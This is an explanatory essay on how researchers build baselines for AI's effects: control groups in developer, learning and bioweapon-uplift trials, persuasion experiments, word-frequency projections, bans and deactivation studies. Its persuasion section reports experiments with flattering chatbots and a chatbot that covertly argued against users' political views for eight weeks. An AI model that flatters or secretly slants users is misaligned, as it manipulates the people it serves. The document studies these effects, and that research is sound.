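Lena's employer could measure how its AI assistant affects staff by asking a random half of them to work without it for a few months. Random assignment would make the two groups comparable only if people agreed to take part and the half assigned to work without AI did so, and both conditions are getting harder to meet.

### Developers who will not work without AI

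METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has run two trials on whether AI speeds up experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2% to 39%.

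METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence interval runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

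The main problem was who took part and which tasks they offered. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

This biases the estimated time saving downward, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and six hours on each of the other four, cutting her total from 100 hours to 70, a reduction of 30%. If she withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, METR sees 60 hours fall to 54, a reduction of only 10%. The lottery makes the comparison fair only for the tasks she submits, which are the ones AI affects least.

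Some developers also undermined the random assignment by finishing fewer of the tasks for which they drew "no AI". One finished none of them. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 5 hours without AI, the other half take 20, and AI shortens every task by a fifth. If she finishes everything, her tasks average 12.5 hours without AI and 10 with it. If she abandons half of the long tasks when she can't use AI, the tasks she finishes without it also average 10 hours, and AI seems to make no difference.

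METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. It adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It also notes that it had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have refused because of the pay rather than attachment to AI. Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Some developers wrote more documentation or better code in one condition than in the other. Some worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken.

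METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade people to work without AI. If METR set the tasks, developers couldn't withhold any, but the results would then be about work they hadn't chosen. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer people would join a study that might take AI away from all their work, and the estimate would be noisier.

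Its other plans need no control group: studying records of how developers use AI, testing what AI agents can do alone, and using questionnaires. The trouble with questionnaires is that people have to guess their own Y(0). In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on a later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9 points. Contractor and Reyes also report that the developers in METR's first trial believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

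### Secret use

People assigned to the control group can also use AI anyway. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve online. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant on the page. The researchers told everyone not to consult outside sources, and a warning appeared if anyone left the page. Even so, 31% of the control group left the page during the task.

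The researchers had saved each person's answer every minute, which let them check the control group for AI use. They found direct traces of AI, such as emojis or pieces of a chatbot conversation, in 6% of the group. Another 7% had left the page and added text in a burst as large as those of people who used the assistant. Together, these checks give an estimate that 13% of the control group used AI, compared with 84% of the people who had the assistant, a gap of 71 percentage points. Both checks would have missed someone who read a chatbot's answer on her phone and typed her own version.

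Suppose using AI adds 10 points to anyone's score. The group with the assistant then gains 0.84 × 10 = 8.4 points on average and the control group gains 1.3, so the trial shows a difference of 7.1. In general,

measured difference = effect of use × (share using AI in the treatment group − share using AI in the control group).

Dividing 7.1 by 0.71 recovers the true effect of 10. Cruces and colleagues chose to report the uncorrected effect of access to the assistant, which was 1.24 standard deviations for people with less education and 0.83 for people with more. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people.) They call these figures conservative estimates of the effect compared with no AI at all. Dividing by the gaps in use would raise them to about 1.8 and 1.2.

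The correction works only if researchers know how many people in each group used AI and secret use helps as much as permitted use. The assignment must change people's scores only by changing whether they use AI, and nobody may use AI just because it is forbidden. There must also be no spillovers, meaning that one person's use doesn't affect another's score. The table shows how estimates of the true effect of 10 change when some of these conditions fail.

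| What happens in the trial | Measured difference | After dividing by 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| All the conditions hold | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| The researchers miss half of the secret users | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Secret use helps only half as much | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| The control group resents the rule and scores 2 points lower | 9.1 | 12.8 |

The third row is a real possibility in the Argentine trial, because the official assistant already had the report that people needed to analyse, while anyone secretly using another chatbot had to copy the report into it. The fourth row would be a danger in METR's trials, where some developers dreaded working without AI.

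Even when the correction works, it estimates the effect only for people whose AI use depends on which group they are assigned to. If 13% would use AI whatever the rules and 16% would not use it even if they had it, the corrected figure describes the remaining 71%. The 13% may be the people AI affects most, and the trial provides no data on how they would do without it.

A trial also needs many more participants as more of the control group secretly uses AI, because the difference it has to detect shrinks while the random variation between people stays the same. When the groups' rates of AI use differ by 71 percentage points, researchers need about twice as many people as they would with perfect compliance. If 64% of the control group used AI, that gap would be 20 points, an effect of 10 would show up as 2, and the trial would need 25 times as many people as with perfect compliance.

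### Aftereffects of earlier use

A control group can follow the rules and still show the effects of AI, because its members used AI before the trial began. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot in which Korean undergraduates wrote two argumentative essays and rated their confidence in their writing from 0 to 100. The average rating was 82.2 among students who could use ChatGPT for both ideas and text, and 61.8 among students with no AI.

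Only 13 students completed the study, and two of them were in the group without AI. The published average and standard deviation imply that those two scored about 45 and 79. Song and colleagues report that the low average came mainly from one student, who normally wrote with AI and found it very hard to write without it. The other was about as confident as the students who had AI. So almost the whole 20-point gap could come from one student losing a tool they relied on.

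Thirteen students are too few to show how AI affects confidence, but their case illustrates a problem with larger trials. Taking AI away from someone who depends on it measures the effect of withdrawal. A university about to ban AI from next month's exams needs to know that effect. But as with quitting social media, it doesn't show what would have happened if the students had never started. Lena writes 12 letters a day with her assistant. She would write 6 if it were taken away and 10 if she had never had one. Taking it away would therefore suggest that it adds 6 letters a day, three times the 2 it actually adds.

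Aftereffects can also make AI's influence look too small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an experiment on British political opinions in which 36% to 42% of the opinion change from a conversation with a chatbot remained a month later. If chatbots had moved everyone's view of a policy by 10 points a month before a new trial, both groups would start with about 4 of those points, and comparing them would miss that earlier influence. A month's break from chatbots before the trial would not be long enough to remove it.

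Earlier AI use may have changed how people write. Contractor and Reyes had students write essays in a supervised room, and an AI detector classified 6.6% of the text from the group without AI as machine-written. They suggest that some students may have cheated, the detector may have made mistakes, or some students may now naturally write like a chatbot.

Song and colleagues recommend measuring how much people normally rely on AI and grouping them by reliance before assigning them to use AI or go without it. Researchers could then see whether the apparent benefit of AI comes mostly from heavy users who have just lost it. But light users don't show what heavy users would have been like without AI, because the two groups probably differed before either used it.

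### AI that arrives through search

Researchers who study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon have had to decide what counts as ordinary internet access. In a human uplift study, some participants attempt a difficult task with an AI system and others without it, usually with access to the internet. The "uplift" is the difference in their performance, and it is commonly defined relative to tools people already have, such as internet search. But search engines now answer many questions with AI, so a control group with an up-to-date search engine also gets some help from AI.

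Some studies therefore aim for what Anthropic has called "2023 level online resources". In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mainly propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests, in which AI models answer set questions without human participants. But they also interviewed people who had run uplift studies, and they warn that 2023 conditions can be hard to recreate. Search engines had since added AI, and people had published a lot of AI-written text. Researchers can block certain sites and search engines, but none of the many ways to do this is obviously correct. Participants may also use a chatbot at home or hear its advice from someone in the other group. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that researchers monitor such leaks and report what they did to prevent them.

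*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it can take to keep a control group fairly free of AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They worked in a laboratory, on computers that the researchers provided. The control group could search the web and watch YouTube. The researchers blocked email, messaging apps and AI summaries in search results, and they blocked chatbots on both the computers and the network. Participants could read online forums but not post questions.

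Four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted using AI occasionally to prepare, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Among people with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. A later analysis of all the tasks combined suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results apply to the models of mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's.

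An internet with AI blocked in this way is better understood as a reference policy that other researchers can copy than as a return to the internet of 2023. Web pages that people wrote with AI stay online, and participants keep whatever they have learned from chatbots. Hong and colleagues also gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before the lottery.

Researchers also have to exclude AI search features from the start, because these are harder to correct for than secret chatbot use. If 13% of a control group secretly use a chatbot, the other 87% still show what happens without one. If everyone sees AI summaries that provide 3 of the 10 points a chatbot would add, the trial finds an effect of 7, and there is no unexposed group from which to calculate the missing 3.

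Whether the control group should have AI depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. A government that wants to know whether chatbots have made biological weapons easier to build since 2023 needs a control group without chatbots. A company about to release a new model may want to know what it adds to the models anyone can already use, so its control group should have those models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many of the capability thresholds used in AI policy don't specify whether the comparison group has AI. It also finds that organisations use "uplift" in different senses, and that OpenAI sometimes uses it to mean the improvement from one model version to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot, also describes uplift as poorly defined and hard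 to measure.

### What experiments on influence compare

Trials of AI's influence on opinions and relationships often give AI to the control group on purpose. This limits what we can conclude from the results.

The study of flattering chatbots in *Science* that Tappin criticised is an example, because its experiments compared a flattering chatbot with an unflattering one. Suppose that people's willingness to apologise averages 40 out of 100 after the flattering conversation and 55 after the other. Flattery has lowered it by 15 points. But the effect of having the flattering chatbot is the sum of two differences:

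flattering chatbot − no chatbot = (flattering − unflattering) + (unflattering − no chatbot).

The experiment measures the effect of flattery, but not the effect of using the flattering chatbot instead of doing whatever people would otherwise have done. If they would have called a loyal friend and ended at 35, the flattering chatbot made them 5 points more willing to apologise. If they would have thought it over alone and ended at 60, it made them 20 points less willing. The 15-point effect of flattery is the same in both cases, and it is the right figure for a company deciding how agreeable to make its chatbot.

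The largest recent field experiment on political influence also has a control group that uses AI. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

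The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because they assign people to have a persuasive conversation, whereas chatbots can't force anyone into one.

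This is good evidence that secretly slanting a chatbot on one topic for two months does little. The experiment also improves on short ones by letting the subject come up in ordinary use. But neither figure estimates how having a chatbot affects political opinion, because all three groups had one. If eight weeks with the unmodified chatbot had shifted everyone's opinions by 0.2 standard deviations compared with having none, Kalla would still have found 0.034 and 0.36, because the 0.2 would be in every group and would cancel out.

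The experiment also tested only one kind of slant. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so supporters and opponents of the policy would move in opposite directions. A company that pushed everyone the same way might change the overall balance of opinion more, and a shift of 1 percentage point can decide a close vote. The experiment did not test what happens when millions of people have the slanted chatbot and repeat its arguments to one another.

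Using AI in the control group is harmless if that use doesn't affect the outcome. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuaders on British policy questions. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. A few minutes of such conversation seems unlikely to change someone's view of a policy, so the control group gives a reasonable estimate of opinion without the persuasive conversation. Because the control group and the group persuaded by AI both talk to a chatbot, any effect of the chatting itself cancels out, which wouldn't happen if the control group sat in silence.

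AI moved opinion by about 13 percentage points compared with this control group. Elite competitive debaters moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The comparison with the debaters is useful when a campaign can send a voter either a chatbot or a human volunteer, because the campaign wants to know how much more the chatbot would persuade her, not the full 13 points. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

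Other researchers have used control groups without AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which the control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. Chatbots persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book with the help of either a chatbot or a traditional search engine. The search-engine group shopped much as many shoppers would if they had no chatbot, as Tappin's substitution baseline requires.

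| Experiment | Treatment group | Control group | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Science* study of flattery | Flattering chatbot | Unflattering chatbot | The effect of more flattery |
| Kalla, hidden persuasion | Slanted chatbot for eight weeks | Unmodified chatbot | The effect of the slant |
| Kalla, open persuasion | Unmodified chatbot, then one persuasive conversation | Unmodified chatbot | The effect of adding that conversation |
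| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuasive chatbot | Neutral chat with ChatGPT | The effect of one persuasive conversation |
| Chen and colleagues | Persuasive chatbot | Unrelated video or blank page | The effect of one persuasive conversation, including any effect of chatting |
| Salvi and colleagues | Shopping with a chatbot | Shopping with a search engine | The effect of replacing search with a chatbot for one purchase |

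None of these experiments measures the effect of living with chatbots for years, though a newspaper could describe any of their results as the effect of AI on what people think or choose. Their results differ partly because their control groups differ.

### Short trials with no AI

Control groups without AI are still possible, despite METR's difficulties. In the spring of 2025, Contractor and Reyes ran a trial at Middlebury College in Vermont, where more than 80% of students already used AI. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, compared with almost none of the others.

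Several features of the design helped. The students put their phones away, and two supervisors watched each room. The advertisements described "a study on learning" and did not mention AI, so students who disliked working without it had no reason to stay away. Students learned about the rule only after they arrived, when a lottery had already assigned them to a room. Attendance was nearly identical in the two groups. Giving up AI for 35 minutes is also much easier than giving it up for half of one's work.

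Access to AI raised students' scores by 7.2 percentage points on a test that everyone took immediately afterwards without AI. Correcting for students who had access but did not use it raises the estimate to 10.4 points, close to the result of dividing 7.2 by 0.7. A week later, the students who had been given access were still 3.9 points ahead, although that estimate is less certain. They were also more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate might account for about a fifth of the immediate gain.

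The trial also shows that "with AI" can be as vague as "without AI". Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, while a few had it write the essay for them. Those few handed in much better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without help. The average effect of ChatGPT depends on how many students use it each way, which could differ at another college.

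Contractor and Reyes collected 24 estimates from 14 other studies of AI and learning. The average improvement was 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They warn that some studies compare AI with another active way of learning, such as taking notes or working through problems in class. A small effect in such a study may mean that the alternative also taught students well, even if they learned a lot from AI.

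Supervision seems to affect secret AI use more than the length of a trial does. Secret use reached an estimated 13% in the Argentine trial, which took only about 20 minutes but let people work unsupervised on their own computers. In the eight-week biology trial, where participants worked in a controlled laboratory, about 5% admitted any use. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first is based on detection and the second includes only use that people admitted.

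This approach suits tasks that people can do in a supervised room, such as learning about gene editing or hearing one argument about a tax. A researcher could recruit people like Dana for an hour, randomly assign each of them to discuss the school loan with a chatbot or read a leaflet about it, and get a trustworthy estimate of the average difference that an hour with the chatbot makes. To measure how years of chatbot use have changed her town's politics, the researcher would have to supervise the whole town, starting before its residents first used AI.

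## Baselines rebuilt from older data, outages and bans

Nobody was monitoring Dana's town before its residents first used AI, but people everywhere left records from those years. Researchers can extend the trends in those records to estimate what the present would look like without AI. They can also wait until something, such as a government ban, cuts people off from AI, and compare them with people who still have it. Neither approach requires finding people who avoid AI by choice.

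### Projecting word counts from before ChatGPT

Research papers make a good test case because databases hold millions of abstracts, the short summaries at the top of papers, covering every year. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 contained each word. They took the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

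Let p be the share of 2024 abstracts that contain a word, and q the share that would have contained it without AI. Kobak and colleagues projected q from the word's share in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0).

In the projection, a word that was becoming more common keeps rising at the same rate for two more years, while one that was becoming rarer stays at its 2022 level, which keeps the estimate of AI's effect cautious. The excess is the word's observed frequency p minus its projected frequency q.

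Suppose chatbots use a made-up word, "elucive", unusually often. It appears in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.2% in 2022, so its expected share in 2024 is 2.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.6%. Its actual share is 7.6%, which is 5 points higher. If human writers have kept to their old trend, AI must have put the word into the extra abstracts, so it helped with at least 5% of all abstracts. The true figure is probably higher, because AI doesn't use "elucive" every time. If 30% of the abstracts it worked on contained the word, it would have helped with (7.6 − 2.6) / (30 − 2.6), or about 18%, of all abstracts.

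The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and "delves" was 28 times as common as expected. Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set raises the lower bound on AI use. Kobak and colleagues tried a set of 10 common words and a set of 291 rare ones, got nearly the same answer from both, and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. Ordinary change in vocabulary is an unlikely explanation, because no word exceeded its expected share by more than 1 point from 2013 to 2019. The pandemic did produce larger increases, but almost all were in words about its subject matter, such as "coronavirus", whereas the excess words of 2024 were mostly stylistic, such as "crucial".

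Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the bound to (p − q)/(1 − q), which allows for abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these" (p), compared with an expected 33% (q), so AI had helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Using sets of words chosen to maximize the bound, they estimate that 68% of that month's abstracts and 89% of its full papers showed signs of AI assistance.

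These figures show how many papers AI helped to write, not how much it changed what the authors thought. A paper counts even if the author only asked a chatbot to fix the grammar.

### From written text into speech

An author can paste a chatbot's words into an abstract without adopting them, but that is much harder to do in unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They have since extended their analysis to April 2026, and it covers 824,634 episodes of mostly spontaneous talk.

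They built a synthetic control for each word rather than extending its earlier trend line. The control was a weighted average of other words' frequencies that tracked the word's own frequency before ChatGPT's release. For "delve", they started with words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who start using "delve" may use those words less. Of the remaining words, they kept the 100 whose usage over the previous six years was most similar to that of "delve", and chose the weights that best matched its history.

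Suppose "elucive" occurred in 10 of every 1,000 episodes before ChatGPT's release, while two comparison words occurred in 8 and 14. A weighted average of the comparison words, with weights of two thirds and one third, also gives 10. If they occur in 9 and 15 episodes after the release, the same weights give a synthetic control of 11, the estimated level of "elucive" without ChatGPT. If "elucive" actually occurs in 16.5, it is 50% above that estimate.

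Use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with an interval from 22% to 63%. When the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 100 comparison words, none departed as sharply from its own control. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The effect on "delve" was weaker in a sample of podcasts on all subjects, at 9%, and in sports podcasts the word was slightly below its control.

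The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words, which Yakura and colleagues say they cannot guarantee. If ChatGPT had also made both comparison words 10% more common, the level of "elucive" without ChatGPT would be 10 instead of 11, and the true effect would be 65%. They argue that a difference between favoured and neutral words would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences. That seems right, but it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

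They also ran an experiment that needed no AI-free baseline. In a picture game, 496 people talked to a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When these people later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The researchers randomized only which words the chatbot used, so the experiment shows that people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary, at least for a few minutes.

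### Why the projection gets weaker each year

Language changes without AI too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Over that time, authors began using the passive voice about half as often and mentioning themselves about twice as often, and most of these changes began long before chatbots. A projection can account for a steady trend, but not for one that would have sped up even without AI. If "elucive" would have gained 0.3 points a year more after 2022 than before, the projection is 0.6 points too low for 2024 and 1.2 points too low for 2026.

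Researchers can estimate the usual size of such errors by projecting to years before ChatGPT, when there should be no gap. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, did this with 398,296 abstracts and found false gaps of at most 2.2 points for single words. In 2026, the verb 시사하다 ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts against an expected 5.3%, a gap of 16.1 points that ordinary drift is very unlikely to explain. Using a set of words instead of one raises the lower bound for 2026 to 33.0%. It falls to 14.7% when the set includes only words that three language models all classified as matters of style, so new research topics may account for some of the difference.

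A test on old data can't show how chatbots have since changed human writing. If scientists pick up words from chatbots and use them in papers they write alone, the method counts those papers as AI-assisted. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct AI use. Counting such papers is an error when estimating AI-assisted writing, but the borrowed words are part of AI's influence on people.

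Writers also learn to avoid words that make people suspect AI. Geng and Trotta found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in the abstracts of papers posted on arXiv soon after other researchers publicly linked such words to ChatGPT in early 2024. The less conspicuous "significant" kept becoming more common. The models have changed too. According to Yakura and colleagues, GPT-3.5 greatly overused "delve" when it edited abstracts, while GPT-5 uses it slightly less than human authors do. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" has fallen to 15% below its synthetic control. Someone who saw only the recent figures might conclude that ChatGPT had never made the word popular.

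Suppose that by 2026 AI helps with half of all abstracts, but authors delete "elucive" so often that only 5% of those abstracts contain it. The old trend predicts that 2.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.0% of all abstracts would contain the word without AI, and the actual figure is 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 5.0 = 4.0%. The lower bound on AI use is the difference between the two, so it has dropped from 5% to 1%, while the true share of abstracts written with AI help has risen from 18% to 50%. The bound is still correct but almost useless. Researchers can look for new marker words, as Lee did, but they still have to project each word's frequency from data before 2023. Holzwarth and colleagues concede that this projection becomes "more tenuous" with time.

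### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned at the end of the month. Italian users had not chosen to give it up, so researchers could compare Italian software developers with those in countries that kept it. They used public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. If, for example, activity fell by 8% in Italy and by 2% elsewhere, they would attribute the 6-point difference to the ban, assuming that Italy would otherwise have changed as the other countries did.

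Researchers have reached different conclusions from this ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported within three weeks that the output of Italian developers had fallen by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. That figure covered only releases (finished versions of software) by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of these developers released anything on a given day, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

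The paper that replaced it, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covers more than 36,000 developers over four working days before the ban and four after it. It reports no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers they couldn't spot. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer of the problems users had reported.

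Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more. Software projects take weeks, so these results are probably a better guide to the ban's effect than a four-day comparison, but other events in Italy also had more time to affect the figures.

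People in Italy could still use AI during the ban on ChatGPT. Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the ban began. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also jumped. Claude, Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their later estimates as a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT. But in their first paper they had suggested that developers produced less because they were busy getting round the ban, which would make the loss look larger. Bonabi and colleagues checked for workarounds and switching to other chatbots, and concluded that neither had much effect on their results.

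Bonabi and colleagues also infer a gain from the loss, writing that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4%. That may be nearly right for April 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and few people could have lost a skill by relying on it. The same inference from a ban today would be much riskier, because many people, like Lena, may now do worse after losing AI than if they had never had it.

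### Outages and paid breaks

A chatbot outage resembles a ban in that users don't choose when it happens. But most outages last only hours, so people can wait or switch to a rival chatbot. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate a longer outage. Ten South Korean office workers and other professionals who relied heavily on chatbots agreed to give them up for four days and write at least five diary entries a day. The diaries and interviews show how people experience withdrawal, but with only ten volunteers and no control group, the study can't show how much AI had changed their work.

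Researchers can randomly assign people to stop using AI if they pay them to do it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). In the summer of 2026, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, paid at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

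Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also reported more social contact, although most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Working time, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

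The effect is small, and people knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group followed the rules, compared with 92% of the one-day group. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, though correcting for this gave similar results. The study excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, much as METR's trials lost developers who refused to work without it.

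Two weeks after the break, when participants were free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered a further survey. If the gap is real, two weeks without AI changed people's habits in ways that outlasted the break, which makes it harder to attribute the result to AI use itself. The reduction in loneliness was also larger for people who had held ChatGPT accounts longer. AI may have displaced more of their social life, or a break may disrupt an old routine more than a new one.

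Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments in which people stop using AI will become more necessary as people who have never used it become harder to find. They are right that a study of new users can't show what AI does to people who have relied on it for years. But the participants quit while most other people carried on, as in most trials of quitting social media, so the results don't show what would happen if everyone stopped.

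### School restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Researchers could compare changes in test scores there with changes in similar districts without restrictions. Within New York, they could also compare middle schools with high schools.

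The main source of contamination would be AI use at home. Suppose 60% of students used chatbots for schoolwork before the ban and 45% still do, because they do homework on their own phones. If using a chatbot lowers a student's test score by 10 points, the ban raises the average by only 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points. A new reading programme or a change in the test could easily hide an effect that small. Students would also still see AI summaries in search results and might learn from worksheets that teachers made with AI.

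Comparisons with other schools could also be misleading. Other districts may bring in their own restrictions, and districts that ban AI may already differ from those that don't, for example because their teachers had seen more cheating. New York's high schools are a convenient comparison at first, but within a few years many of their students will have spent middle school under the ban.

The ban takes chatbots away from a 13-year-old who has used them for two years, while a six-year-old in New York may never have used one for schoolwork. If the restrictions last and families mostly follow them at home, the youngest students could eventually show what learning is like for children who grow up without using chatbots, though people around them would still use them.

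### What these baselines can still establish

In 2026, a projection from pre-ChatGPT data can still reveal a large, sudden change across a whole population, including in people who have never used a chatbot. It needs long, steady records, so it works for the vocabulary of abstracts but would work badly for elections, where results swing from year to year even without AI. Lee tested projections up to four years ahead, which covers 2022 to 2026, so an estimate for 2027 would go beyond those tests.

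Bans and paid breaks can still show what happens in the first days or weeks after people lose AI. A hospital preparing for an outage needs to know this, including the effects of its staff's current reliance on AI. In Dana's town, blocking chatbots for the week before the ballot could show how residents vote when they have just lost access, but their opinions would still reflect what they had read and heard from chatbots in earlier years.

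## Audits of recommendation feeds

A platform can keep a user's feed but remove the ranking by showing posts from the same accounts in another order. Researchers who audit feeds compare the two versions. Most measure exposure, meaning which posts people see, and a few also measure whether opinions change.

The usual measure of exposure is amplification. Take two groups of equal size, one with the ranked feed and one with a baseline feed. Let R be the number of people in the first group who see at least one post from some source, and B the number in the second. Then

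amplification = R / B − 1.

A result of 0% means the ranking doesn't change the source's reach, 100% means the ranking doubles it, and −50% means the ranking halves it.

The choice of baseline can reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose the Yes campaign in Dana's town has 300 followers and posts 20 times a day, while the No campaign has 600 followers and posts twice a day. One auditor compares the platform's ranking with a newest-first feed. Most people read only the top of their feed, so all 300 Yes followers see a Yes post, but only 150 of the No followers see a No post. Another auditor compares the ranking with a digest of the latest post from every account a person follows. Everyone reads the digest to the end, so all 300 Yes followers see a Yes post and all 600 No followers see a No post.

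| | Yes campaign | No campaign |
|---|---|---|
| People reached by the ranked feed | 240 | 300 |
| People reached by the newest-first feed | 300 | 150 |
| People reached by the digest | 300 | 600 |
| Amplification compared with newest-first | −20% | +100% |
| Amplification compared with the digest | −20% | −50% |

The first auditor concludes that the ranking favours the No campaign, and the second that it favours the Yes campaign. Both counted correctly. Their results differ because the Yes campaign posts often, which gets it more space in the newest-first feed but not in the digest.

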